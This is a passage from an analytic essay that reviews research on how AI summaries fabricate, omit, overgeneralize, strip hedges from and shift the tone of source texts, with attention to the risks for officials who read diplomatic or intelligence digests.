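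Another of Perplexity's changes matters more for diplomacy. The European Parliament had declared that the criteria for joining the European Union "are not up for negotiation", but Perplexity quoted it as saying that the criteria "remain unmet". This replaced a refusal to bargain with an assessment of Türkiye's progress. A Turkish official who read only Perplexity's version could reasonably think that the terms were open to discussion. The quotation marks make the error worse because readers usually take them to mean that the wording is unchanged.

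The type of question mattered a good deal. Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found significant problems in 46% of the answers to "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" and 47% of those about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but only 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. The assistants had the most trouble with fast-moving stories, long sequences of events with several actors, and disputed claims that needed clear attribution, all of which are present in an international crisis. They refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, so they rarely warned readers of a problem by declining to answer.

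Assistants may be improving. An earlier BBC test, which used answers from December 2024, found significant problems in 51% of them. The test also found that 13% of the quotations from BBC articles were altered or missing from the article, according to Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism. In the EBU and BBC's comparison of only the BBC's share of the two rounds, significant problems of any kind fell from 51% to 37% of answers, and significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The size of any improvement is uncertain because the two rounds used different questions and partly different versions of the products, with a few hundred answers in each. Newer versions have replaced the ones in both rounds.

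### Apple's news notifications

Models can fabricate facts even when the source text is very short. In December 2024, the notification summary feature of Apple Intelligence, Apple's AI software, combined several BBC News alerts into one line on some iPhones. The line began with a false claim that Luigi Mangione, the suspect in the killing of the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this. The BBC, which complained to Apple, said the rest of the notification, about Syria and South Korea, was accurate.

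In January 2025, after more false summaries of news alerts, Apple suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps. It restored the summaries as an optional feature later that year with iOS 26, adding a warning that summarizing may change a headline's meaning.

We can't calculate an error rate from this case because nobody outside Apple knows how many summaries were correct. The feature also used a small model that ran on the phone, and agencies have access to much stronger ones. But a stronger model would leave the reader in the same position. The false line appeared under the BBC's name, next to two true items, on a screen that people glance at for a second or two. Only someone who opened the app would have found out that there was no such story.

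### Twenty digests in a morning

Suppose that a model fabricates something in 5% of its digests, a round number near the lower end of Vectara's launch results. For one digest that may be tolerable. An official who reads $n$ digests, each with a chance $p$ of containing a fabrication, meets at least one with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^n,$$

provided that the errors are independent. For 20 digests at 5%, this is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. At 3.3%, the best rate at Vectara's launch, it is 49%, and at Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6% it is 95%. To keep the chance below 5%, the model would have to fabricate in no more than about one digest in 390.

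Most of those fabrications won't matter. None of these studies measured how often a fabrication would alter a decision, but suppose one in ten would change what the official thinks or does. Then 0.5% of digests would contain such an error, and the chance of meeting one in 20 digests would be about 10%. For a routine briefing, a 10% chance of one misleading detail may be acceptable given the time saved. It is less acceptable if the official reads 20 digests every day of a two-week crisis.

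The errors are unlikely to be independent, however. Fabrication rates rise with the length and complexity of the text, and the assistants that the EBU and BBC tested did worst on fast-moving events, so a crisis probably makes all of that day's digests harder to get right. If the rate is 3% on nine days out of ten and 23% on the tenth, it still averages 5%, but the chance of at least one fabrication among 20 digests is 46% on an ordinary day and over 99% on a bad one. Averaged over all days, that chance is 51%, lower than the 64% for independent errors at a constant 5% rate. But a bad day brings an average of 4.6 fabrications, when the official has the least time to check for them.

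Digests can also share an error because they share a source text. If five agencies report on the same letter and one model summarizes all five reports, it may misread the letter the same way each time. Using different models would help, but perhaps only partly, because they can make the same mistake. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as Pope, though he had died in April. That error came from outdated knowledge rather than a misread message, but both kinds of error can mislead readers when several digests repeat them. An official who finds the same wrong 48-hour deadline in three digests will probably take the second and third as confirmation of the first.

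## What do model summaries leave out?

When a summary omits a fact, readers see nothing on the page to doubt. In medicine, where doctors have compared model summaries with patients' records, they have found omissions at least as often as false statements. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch et al., 2026) cites two evaluations. In one, clinicians reviewed 147 AI summaries of patient charts and flagged 46 omissions and 5 fabrications. In the other, 47% of emergency department summaries by GPT-4 had omissions and 42% had fabrications.

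### Why omissions are harder to count

A checker can find fabrications by starting from the summary's claims, but finding omissions means starting from the source, most of which a summary should leave out. Lin and colleagues took the notes from 5,000 hospital stays, about 2.9 million sentences, and had a language model compare each sentence with the summary that a clinician had written. The clinicians' summaries directly stated the content of 5.9% of the sentences, indirectly reflected another 30.5%, and did not reflect the other 63.5% at all. That is about 370 missing sentences for an average stay, so a program that reported every one would raise hundreds of false alarms about a good summary.

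Somebody therefore has to decide first what the summary should contain. One method is to write a list of key facts and calculate recall, the share of the list that the summary covers. If fact $i$ has weight $w_i$, and $c_i$ is 1 when the summary covers it and 0 when it doesn't,

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If all five sentences of the naval message count equally, the truncated digest, which stops before the denial of war and the envoy, scores 60%. The soothing digest, which keeps only the envoy's talks, scores 20%. If the denial and the envoy each count three times as much as any other sentence, both digests score 33%.

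Many automatic evaluation methods don't measure recall. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) notes that early ones measured only precision, the share of a text's statements that are correct. Some later ones compare the number of correct facts with a fixed number that every answer should contain. A digest could reach that number with true but minor facts, such as details about the weather, and still omit the important ones.

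*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* uses another method, testing which questions a reader can still answer from the summary. The choice of questions then matters as much as the weights. A reader of the hardened digest, which dropped the "if", would answer yes to "Will they fire on our ships?" The missing condition shows up when the reader is asked "What would make them fire?" and can't answer.

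Experts who read the source and mark what is missing from an answer can catch omissions that nobody thought to put on a checklist. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about scientific papers. When asked how researchers had tested a microphone before using it, the system correctly named all four measurements but left out the calibration settings, the equipment and the test environment. The answer would have received full marks on a checklist of only the four measurements.

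### Software that looks for gaps

Lin and colleagues trained a program on clinicians' past choices. For a new hospital stay, it ranks every sentence in the notes by how likely a clinician would be to include it. A language model then checks whether the AI summary covers the top 100. In a blinded test on 25 stays, two clinicians reviewed the program's ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each summary written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, at least one of them confirmed 5.6 of the ten as meaningful omissions. When a language model judged importance instead, the figure was 3.3. Confirmation by one clinician out of two is a lenient standard, and the count gives a trivial omission the same weight as a dangerous one. Copying the method also has a drawback, because a version trained on old intelligence briefs would learn to ignore whatever past editors routinely cut, including what they were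 wrong to cut.

Karkehabadi and colleagues find out whether a summary covers a fact by changing that fact in the source. In the naval message, one could change "Thursday" to "Friday" and leave the digest alone. A model should now give a lower probability to a digest that mentions Thursday, while the probability of the truncated digest, which doesn't mention the talks, should hardly move. If $\ell(S \mid D)$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in summary $S$ given source $D$, and $D'$ is the altered source, the measure is

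$$\Delta = \ell(S \mid D) - \ell(S \mid D'),$$

and a small $\Delta$ suggests an omission.

They tested this on 80 pairs of summaries, in which one summary covered a chosen fact and the other left it out. The score is the chance that the method rates a random summary with the omission as more suspicious than a random one without it, so guessing gets 0.5. The method scored between 0.76 and 0.83, depending on the model, while eight other detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.64. The lowest score came from a version of EmbedKDECheck, which Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues proposed in *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* as a lightweight check for clinical use. However, merely rewording the source also changed the probabilities, and adjusting for that lowered the new method's scores to about 0.6. The method also can't choose which facts to test, so someone has to suspect that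 a particular fact is missing before the software can check for it.

### Minority views

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured how well summaries represent unpopular opinions. Its dataset, DeliberationBank, contains the written opinions of 3,000 people in the US, 300 on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and then rated a summary on four criteria, including how well it represented that opinion. The researchers trained a small judge model on these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on a scale from 0 to 1.

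To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked the writers whether their view differed from that of most Americans. On tariffs, the summaries represented people who said their view differed less well than the rest, by up to 0.08. On how AI changes life, the gap was about 0.02. The best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07 on the average of all four criteria. The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, such as the view that tariffs restart conversations about race. The summaries also represented the writers of these opinions less well, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly drawn groups of the same size showed a gap of 0.001 to 0.002, so the small size of the minority groups doesn't explain the result.

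Fewer than one in ten of these people belonged to both minorities. Many who felt outnumbered held fairly ordinary views but expressed them hesitantly. One wasn't sure whether tariffs would help or harm and wanted more data. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* suggests that summaries overlook such people because they write less confidently. If that is right, a cautious analyst who disagrees with colleagues is at a disadvantage both for holding a minority view and for expressing it hesitantly.

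I would not read too much into the exact size of the gaps.

The judge model's scores correlate with human ratings at about 0.48, which is better than any general-purpose model but far from perfect. Some gap between common and rare views is also unavoidable if a summary gives each view space in proportion to its support. The study shows that summaries represent unusual opinions less fully than common ones, but not whether the gap is larger than the difference in support would justify.

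### When reports disagree

Giving each view space in proportion to the number of sources that hold it is defensible for opinions but works poorly for factual reports, where one well-placed source can be right and nine others wrong, or all nine can be repeating the same rumour. Some summarization software favours whatever is best connected to the rest of the material. *A Training-Free Mixture-of-Agents Framework for Multi-Document Summarization using LLMs and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a system that sorts the content of several documents into "communities" and gives each a centrality score from 0 to 1. The system prompts a model to write three to five sentences, emphasize the most central communities, and acknowledge conflict in any community flagged for internal contradictions.

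Suppose nine reports describe a routine naval exercise and a tenth says the ships are loading live torpedoes. If the software puts the tenth report in its own community, that community will probably have a low score, and it will contain no internal contradiction to flag. The model could then leave out the torpedoes to meet the five-sentence limit, because nothing in the prompt tells it to keep them.

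A model can also blend conflicting accounts into one. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) calls this a drift toward "spurious consensus", which earlier researchers had noticed in summaries of conflicting scientific evidence. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), a study of divergent accounts of history, illustrates it with one source that claims 15,000 casualties and another that claims 1,500. A summary that averaged them to 8,250 would report a figure that neither source supports.

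Better instructions improve summaries. In *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, a prompt telling the model to preserve conflict made summaries more neutral and better at attributing claims to their sources. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) contains a similar prompt for news, with instructions to include details that appear in only some articles and both versions of any important conflict. Such prompts take almost no effort to add, so an agency has little excuse for not using them. But they risk false balance, because a digest that always gives both versions can make a baseless report look like a credible alternative to a solid one.

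### The beginning, the middle and the end

A summary can be mostly accurate and still neglect much of its source. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 readers to judge summaries of recent fiction they had already read, 26 books in all. Five models had summarized each book, cutting it on average from about 121,000 tokens to 600. Judging the five summaries of one book took about 11 hours. The readers often complained of missing events, details and themes, whichever model had written the summary. Even the two strongest models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, gave too much weight to the end of the book and too little to the beginning. Yet the readers rated about 90% of Claude 3 Opus's claims as faithful.

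*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that summaries matched the beginning of their source slightly more closely than the middle or end. Average similarity ranged from 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning, 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle and 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. The beginning scored at least 5% higher than the middle in only about 4% to 8% of cases.

When a model reads a set of documents, it seems most likely to miss information in the middle. The usual test, which *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses, gives a model 20 documents and moves the one with the answer from first place to last. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites a 2023 study of this kind in which accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, highest when the relevant text came first or last. It also cites a study of tweets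 in different dialects, in which summaries could favour whichever group came first. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) mentions a "middle curse", in which many models ignore material from the middle of the source. However, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that changing the order of the opinions had no meaningful effect. Position effects therefore depend on the model and the material, and an agency would have to measure them on its own reports. Shuffling the documents and running the summary again is an easy way to start.

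### Losses that don't average out

Across many summaries, the gaps cancel out if the losses are random. In *LLMs and Systematic Measurement Error*, revised in July 2026, Grieser, Cookson, Fathollahi and Venugopal examine errors of omission and of "injection", meaning content that the model adds. They had four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, summarize the risk disclosures and earnings calls of S&P 500 companies from 2005 to 2024. In *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text*, LeCompte describes their question as whether the measures that models extract from text are more like new data or a biased filter.

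A made-up example shows why it matters whether omissions are systematic. An adversary sends 100 messages, each with one threat and one reassurance. If a model drops 20% of both at random, the digests contain about 80 of each, which preserves the balance. If it drops 10% of the threats and 40% of the reassurances, the digests contain 90 threats and 60 reassurances. The adversary then seems to threaten 50% more often than it reassures, and reading more digests makes this false pattern look more certain.

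FutureSearch's *How to Summarize Earnings Releases with AI Without Missing What Matters*, which draws on one practitioner's experience, says that models capture information that seems interesting and miss boring details that a careful investor would keep. Its author compared summaries of S&P 500 earnings releases with high-quality forecasts to find out which details mattered.

### What an intelligence digest might lose

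None of these studies used intelligence reports, so we can only infer how their findings apply to a crisis. They most strongly support the worry that a summary will omit a lone dissenting report. Such a report is rare, it contradicts the majority, and its author may have hedged it, all of which seem to make omission more likely.

It is less certain whether a summary will leave out a reassurance at the end of a long speech. If a model summarizes only that speech, it may include the end, as happened with the books in Kim and colleagues' study. But if the speech is the seventh of 15 documents in one request, its last paragraph is near the middle of the input, where the model may be more likely to omit it. "We do not seek war" is also a stock phrase, and a model may treat it as one of the boring details.

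A report that an expected event did not happen is easy to leave out of a summary because it is dull. Lin and colleagues give "All other systems reviewed and are negative" as an example of a sentence that left no trace in the clinician's summary. A doctor can usually omit that, but in a crisis, "No unusual activity at the missile bases" may be the best evidence that no attack is coming. If a digest of 40 reports never mentions the bases, the official reading it can't tell whether nothing happened there, nobody looked, or the model dropped the line.

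### When an omission does no harm

Summaries are meant to leave things out, but that justifies omitting only material the reader doesn't need. Cutting such material can help, because a full text can mislead a hurried reader by burying what matters. *Bloated Disclosures* (2023) used GPT-3.5 to condense company reports and earnings calls. According to *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (2024), the summaries were richer in information than the originals, and overlong originals can slow the market's response to news.

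An omission is harmless if the reader can infer the missing fact from what remains, or if the fact would not change what the reader believes or does. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) describes an omission that meets neither condition. On an earnings call, the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin said that it could not yet put a figure on its opportunity in Golden Dome, a planned US missile shield, and that it could not rule out further problems in older helicopter and missile programmes. A summary by GPT-5.4-mini named munitions and Golden Dome as the main new upside and left out the warning about the older programmes. A second model, acting as an investor, gave a neutral assessment of the company when it was given the full text or a summary that kept both qualifications, but a bullish one when it was given GPT-5.4-mini's summary. That summary also overclaimed, and the investor was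 a model, so this case doesn't show how people would react to an omission alone. Giving the same reader both texts and comparing the decisions is still a practical way to test a summary.

Lin and colleagues describe MED-OMIT, a 2025 method that weights each fact missing from a medical summary by its effect on a simulated diagnosis. A missing fact counts for more if it would make a doctor consider a different disease. This comes closer to grading omissions by harm than a simple count does, but it can miss a fact that changes the treatment but not the diagnosis.

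By this standard, facts about causes deserve particular care. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies misleading news, including deliberate omission, which a later section covers. In its example, a story about protests leaves out the background and causes, which makes the conflict between protesters and police look worse. A naval digest could do the same by accident if it reported "Their forces are on higher alert" but left out that the alert began the day after the reader's own fleet started an exercise nearby.

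## Do summaries change how certain or how hostile a message sounds?

A summary can keep a fact but drop the word that shows how certain the writer is of it. Researchers have measured this mostly in medicine and science, where models tend to make claims sound more certain or more general than the source does. Their measurements of tone are cruder and show shifts in both directions.

### Hedges in medical notes

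Du and colleagues collected 1,200 clinical documents, including radiology reports and hospital discharge summaries. A program searched them for phrases such as "likely" and "cannot exclude" and linked each phrase to the finding it qualified. It found 9,184 such pairs, spanning five levels of certainty.

| Level | Typical wording | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly absent | "no evidence of", "denies" | 3,233 |
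| Probable | "likely", "consistent with" | 2,147 |
| Possible | "may represent", "cannot exclude" | 2,631 |
| Undetermined | "unclear", "equivocal" | 467 |
| Only something to check | "rule out", "workup for" | 706 |

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b (an open model from OpenAI) then summarized each document for the doctor taking over the patient's care. The plain prompt was a request for a concise, accurate summary of the most important information. A guarded prompt added several rules, including "Do not convert uncertain or hedged statements into definite statements."

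| Model | Prompt | Findings still in the summary | Of these, same level as the source | Of these, now a flat assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Plain | 55% | 43% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Guarded | 68% | 63% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Plain | 50% | 46% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Guarded | 62% | 63% | 24% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Plain | 53% | 44% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Guarded | 59% | 56% | 29% |

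With the plain prompt, the summaries dropped about half of the findings, which is normal for a summary. But fewer than half of the remaining findings kept their original level of certainty, and about two in five lost their qualifying phrase. The share of all marked findings that reached the next doctor at their original level of certainty (the third column multiplied by the fourth) was 23% to 24% with the plain prompt and 33% to 42% with the guarded one.

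Almost all of these mistakes made findings sound more certain, whereas random mistakes would have gone in both directions. With the plain prompt, the models made 43% to 47% of the surviving findings more certain, counting smaller steps such as "possible" to "probable", and about 2% less certain.

The exact rates deserve some caution. More than a third of the pairs are firm negatives such as "no pneumonia", which contain no hedge, and the published rates combine them with the real hedges. If firm negatives make up the same share of the summaries and three-quarters of them kept their level, an overall rate of 45% would mean that only 29% of the hedges kept theirs. However, the models may have done better than the table suggests. Two reviewers checked a sample of 891 pairs and found that the program had extracted only 82% of them correctly. Du and colleagues also don't explain how the scoring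 recognized reworded hedges, so it may have counted some of them as lost.

### Why a model drops a hedge that it can recognize

To test whether models understand these phrases, Du and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 short passages, 100 from each level of certainty. They asked it to quote the words that showed how certain the writer was and to name the level. It named the right level 78% of the time, doing best on firm negatives and worst on "possible", which is easy to confuse with the levels on either side. When it wrote summaries, it kept the level of only 46% of the findings it included. The two tests used different mixes of levels, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

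Du and colleagues suggest that models learn from texts whose writers left out hedges for simplicity, and that summarizing models prioritize brevity and fluency over preserving uncertainty. This fits the way a model writes, one token at a time. In the recognition test, the question is about the hedge, so the model is likely to give it as the answer. A request for a concise summary doesn't mention the hedge, and the sentence reads well with or without "possible", so the model may leave it out.

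The guarded prompt supports this explanation, because it raised preservation by 12 to 19 percentage points without giving the models any new information about the words. It also included instructions to add nothing and to keep the original level of detail, so the gain can't all be attributed to the rule about hedges. Even with the guarded prompt, 24% to 29% of the surviving findings became flat assertions, so such a rule doesn't make a digest safe to quote. An agency should still put one into its prompts, since it takes almost no effort to add.

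The models preserved hedges less often when they rewrote the documents in plain language for patients. They kept the original level of certainty in 34% to 39% of the surviving findings with the plain prompt and 43% to 48% with the guarded prompt. A digest for a non-specialist minister may be more like this task than like a note from one doctor to another.

BERTScore, a common automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, hardly differed between the two kinds of summary. The plain summaries scored 82% to 85% and the guarded ones 85% to 86%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of findings with the right level rose by 19 points, while the similarity score rose by only about 2.5. A vendor who reports only a high similarity score has therefore shown little about whether its summaries preserve hedges.

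The loss can also build up when one summary is used to write another. If each of two models preserves the strength of 45% of the findings it summarizes, only about 20% of the findings in the final summary will have their original strength. If each preserves 63%, about 40% will. The second model can't restore a hedge that the first removed, because it doesn't have the original text.

### From one result to a general rule

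A summary can also broaden a claim without removing a hedge. "The drug helped the patients in this trial" and "The drug helps patients" express equal certainty, but the second covers many more people. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, by Peters and Chin-Yee, examined 4,900 summaries by ten models for this broadening. Of these, 4,300 summarized abstracts and 600 summarized full articles. The sources came from leading journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*.

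A conclusion counted as broad if it made a claim about a whole category without a number or a word like "many", described the result in the present tense, or recommended an action. In one case, a trial had found that a weekly dose of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people. In Llama 3.3 70B's summary, this became a statement that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease, without the dose, the 26 weeks or the comparison with a placebo.

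The effect is clearest in the medical abstracts because the originals were cautious. Only 20 of the 100 had a broad conclusion.

| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion, simple prompt | Summaries with a broad conclusion, prompt that forbids inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 of 100 | 46 of 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| DeepSeek | 46 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 of 100 | 56 of 100 |
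| ChatGPT-4o | 65 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 of 100 | 93 of 100 |

The models again mostly broadened conclusions rather than narrowing them. With the simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 medical abstracts and narrowed those of 3, while Llama 3.3 70B broadened 71 and narrowed 2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 14 and narrowed 3. Claude 2, an older model that summarized all 200 abstracts, was an exception, broadening 10 and narrowing 13. None of the three Claude models' summaries differed from the abstracts by more than chance could explain, so the broadening is not inevitable.

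A broad conclusion can be correct, since many findings apply beyond the people in a study. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified each claim. They compared summaries with the original text, which is the right standard for a test of faithfulness. But their measure is sensitive to style, since changing "was" to "is" can be enough for a conclusion to count as broader. Some of the broad conclusions also kept a "may" or a "suggests", so this study and the medical one measure different losses.

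### The comparison with human summaries

People exaggerate too, so Peters and Chin-Yee compared models with experts. They had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarize 100 medical articles that specialists had already summarized for NEJM Journal Watch, a service for doctors. The models' summaries contained significantly more broad conclusions than the articles, while the specialists' summaries did not. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

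An odds ratio compares odds, not percentages. If a share $p$ of summaries has a broad conclusion, the odds are $p/(1-p)$. If 20% of the human summaries had broad conclusions, their odds would be 0.25. The odds for the models would then be $4.85 \times 0.25 = 1.21$, which is a share of 55%. The models' share would be 2.7 times the human share, not 4.85 times.

The abstract of the study nevertheless calls the models' summaries "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalizations. Utrecht University's announcement of the result, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, uses similar words. It also says that models draw "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, but the study measured broader conclusions, not inaccurate ones. The experts at NEJM Journal Watch are a demanding comparison because they write for other doctors and have little to gain from hype.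 Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that press offices might do worse.

### Asking for accuracy

The second prompt in the table told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies. Across the abstracts, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was again the exception. The paper compares this effect to people thinking of a pink elephant when told not to, but presents the idea as untested.

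This seems to contradict the medical study, in which a stricter, "guarded" prompt helped. One difference is that the guarded prompt specifically warned against turning hedged statements into definite ones, whereas "do not introduce any inaccuracies" doesn't specify what counts as an inaccuracy. A model could follow that instruction and still write "is effective", which looks accurate. The studies also used different models, texts and measures, and neither tested the other's prompt. Until somebody does, the safest lesson is that an agency has to test its prompt on its own documents, because a sensible instruction can make summaries worse.

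Changing the software's settings has also had mixed results. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0, the least random setting, than at 0.7. But Du and colleagues ran all three of their models at 0, and the hedges still disappeared.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the cause is the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. During this training, people rate sample answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters liked. If raters prefer confident answers that apply widely, the model learns to give them. That could also explain why most of the newer models in the study did worse than the older ones, though ChatGPT-4.5 did better than ChatGPT-4o, the other newer model from OpenAI. All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier, so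 the study can't show whether current ones are better.

Intelligence reports contain many limits of the kind these summaries dropped. A hypothetical report might read, "On 3 March, two of the brigade's five battalions moved fuel forward." A summary that dropped those limits might read, "The brigade is moving fuel forward." The summary would not make up an event, but it would turn one observation of two battalions into a continuing movement by all five.

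### What "possible" means to a model

Even when a summary keeps a hedge, the model may have interpreted it differently from how the writer meant it. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on eleven expressions of probability, ten times each, and compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and their numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly matched the human averages.

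Models and people differed most on "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. The human average combines two common readings, since some people take the word to mean a chance close to zero and others a chance close to 50%. A model that treats "possible" as an even chance is using the higher reading, which is the more alarming one if the possible event is an attack.

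Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, reached a similar result with a different method. They collected human ratings of 115 expressions, about 336 ratings for each, and asked models to answer exam-style questions and describe their confidence in words. For each word, they then calculated the probability that best predicted whether the answer was right. Models often used words like "possible" to express much less uncertainty than people take them to mean.

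A model that overstates a risk when it reads "possible" could also understate one when it writes "unlikely". The models that Petridis and colleagues tested also gave "unlikely" and "improbable" somewhat higher numbers than people do. A model might therefore call a modest risk of attack "unlikely", and the reader would take the risk to be lower than the model's own estimate. Neither study tested summaries, so it is unknown how often these errors occur in them.

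Some models are not even consistent with themselves. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and later asked the same model what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points on average. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was also used in the test with clinical notes, was off by 15. GPT-5.4 nano was off by almost 27, worse than the average error of 25 points from answering 50 every time. The weakest results came mostly from small models, which are attractive to agencies that have to run software on their own computers.

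Intelligence services have long tried to prevent such misunderstandings between people by using standardized scales, which assign a probability range to each of a few expressions. According to Petridis and colleagues, earlier research found enough agreement on five expressions, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", to build such scales, although the middle one, "possible", remains a problem. A scale helps the reader only if the summary keeps the exact words. If an analyst writes "likely" in the defined sense and a model changes it to "expected to", the new phrase has no defined range, and the reader can't tell that the original did. A rule against changing these few words would be easy to write and to check with a simple program. The rule wouldn't help with an adversary's message, because its author follows no such scale.

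### Tone in news interviews

None of these studies measured hostility. The closest large measurement is of sentiment, meaning whether a text sounds positive, neutral or negative. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had models summarize 1,000 news interviews from CNN and NPR and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini then labelled the sentiment of each source and summary, and every pair with different labels counted as a change.

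On average, 21.86% of the summaries changed the label. The published version of the study, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, covers five families of models and reports a figure of 26.42%. It also contains an experiment on buying decisions, described in the next section. The earlier draft gives the direction of each change. Its results for the news interviews follow.

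| Model | All changes | Towards negative | Towards positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.8% | 10.6% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.9% | 10.3% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.1% | 10.1% | 12.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | 26.2% | 9.8% | 16.4% |

The last two columns are sums of the draft's more detailed categories. Most changes were between negative and neutral, in either direction, and almost none were between positive and negative. Summaries became milder slightly more often than harsher. These shifts would nearly cancel out over hundreds of interviews, but that doesn't help an official who reads a summary of a single message.

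Most models changed the tone of the product reviews less often, in 14.5% to 16% of cases, though Phi-3 mini did so in 34.5%. The most common change was from positive to neutral. So the direction of the change depends on the material, and nobody has measured it for diplomatic messages.

All four models were small or old even when the draft appeared, and no agency would choose them today. A more basic weakness is that the scoring relies on a model to label each text. If the labels were right 90% of the time and the mistakes were independent, two texts with exactly the same tone would get different labels more than 18% of the time, which would explain most of the changes in the table. In practice, the labelling model probably makes similar mistakes on a text and its summary, so the share of false alarms should be lower, but some of the changes are surely not real.

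Other shifts are real but defensible. Alessa and colleagues give the example of a tablet review that opens with warm praise and ends with the buyer returning the product. GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary mentioned the praise briefly, listed the faults and reported the return, and the sentiment label changed from neutral to negative. Many readers would call that summary fair, since the buyer returned the tablet.

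The researchers also tested two ways to prevent changes in sentiment. With Llama 3 8B, a prompt that warned against altering the sentiment reduced changes in the interviews from 21.9% to 21.0%, but increased them in the product reviews from 14.5% to 15.2%. Making the model less likely to choose negative words lowered the rate for reviews to 13.6%. This second method would be a poor choice for summarizing an adversary's message, because it would make the model less likely to use negative words even when the sender had used them.

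### Negative and hostile are different things

Sentiment is a weak guide to hostility, because a threat can sound cheerful ("We look forward to teaching you a lesson") and a conciliatory message can sound negative ("We regret the deaths of your sailors"). *How Diplomacy Reshapes Online Discourse* (Shin, Moon and Singhal, 2026) reports a similar problem in Reddit posts about North Korea and three other countries, written around the 2018 and 2019 summits between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average sentiment was −0.27 for posts that presented a country as a threat and −0.08 for posts about diplomacy, but the scores overlapped heavily. If they follow a bell curve, a random threat post scores below a random diplomacy post only about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance.

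Shin and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini sort the posts by subject instead, as threat, diplomacy, economic, humanitarian or neutral. Two military officers who specialize in North Korea labelled 500 posts for comparison. They agreed on 82% before discussing their differences, and the model matched their joint labels on 85%. That is a good result for a small, cheap model, though it was labelling posts rather than summarizing them.

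The model found 86% of the posts that the officers had labelled as threats but only 77% of the posts about diplomacy. In 17 cases, it called a post about summits or negotiations neutral because the post was written in a factual way. It made mistakes most often on posts about North Korea (18%) and least often on those about Iran (11.6%).

A signal of restraint is easy to misread in this way because it often contains no friendly words. For example, a report might say that North Korea held a military parade and left out its long-range missiles. A model that relies on the wording will call the report neutral or threatening because it is about soldiers and weapons. An officer who remembers the missiles in earlier parades may see a gesture towards the other side. A digest would have to mention the missing missiles to convey that gesture, but a natural way to shorten the report is "North Korea held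 a military parade". If models summarize messages the way GPT-4o-mini labels them, they will lose quiet signals of goodwill more often than open threats. This is an inference from a labelling test, but it concerns the kind of signal that matters most when two governments are trying to back away from a fight.

### A new angle in a single sentence

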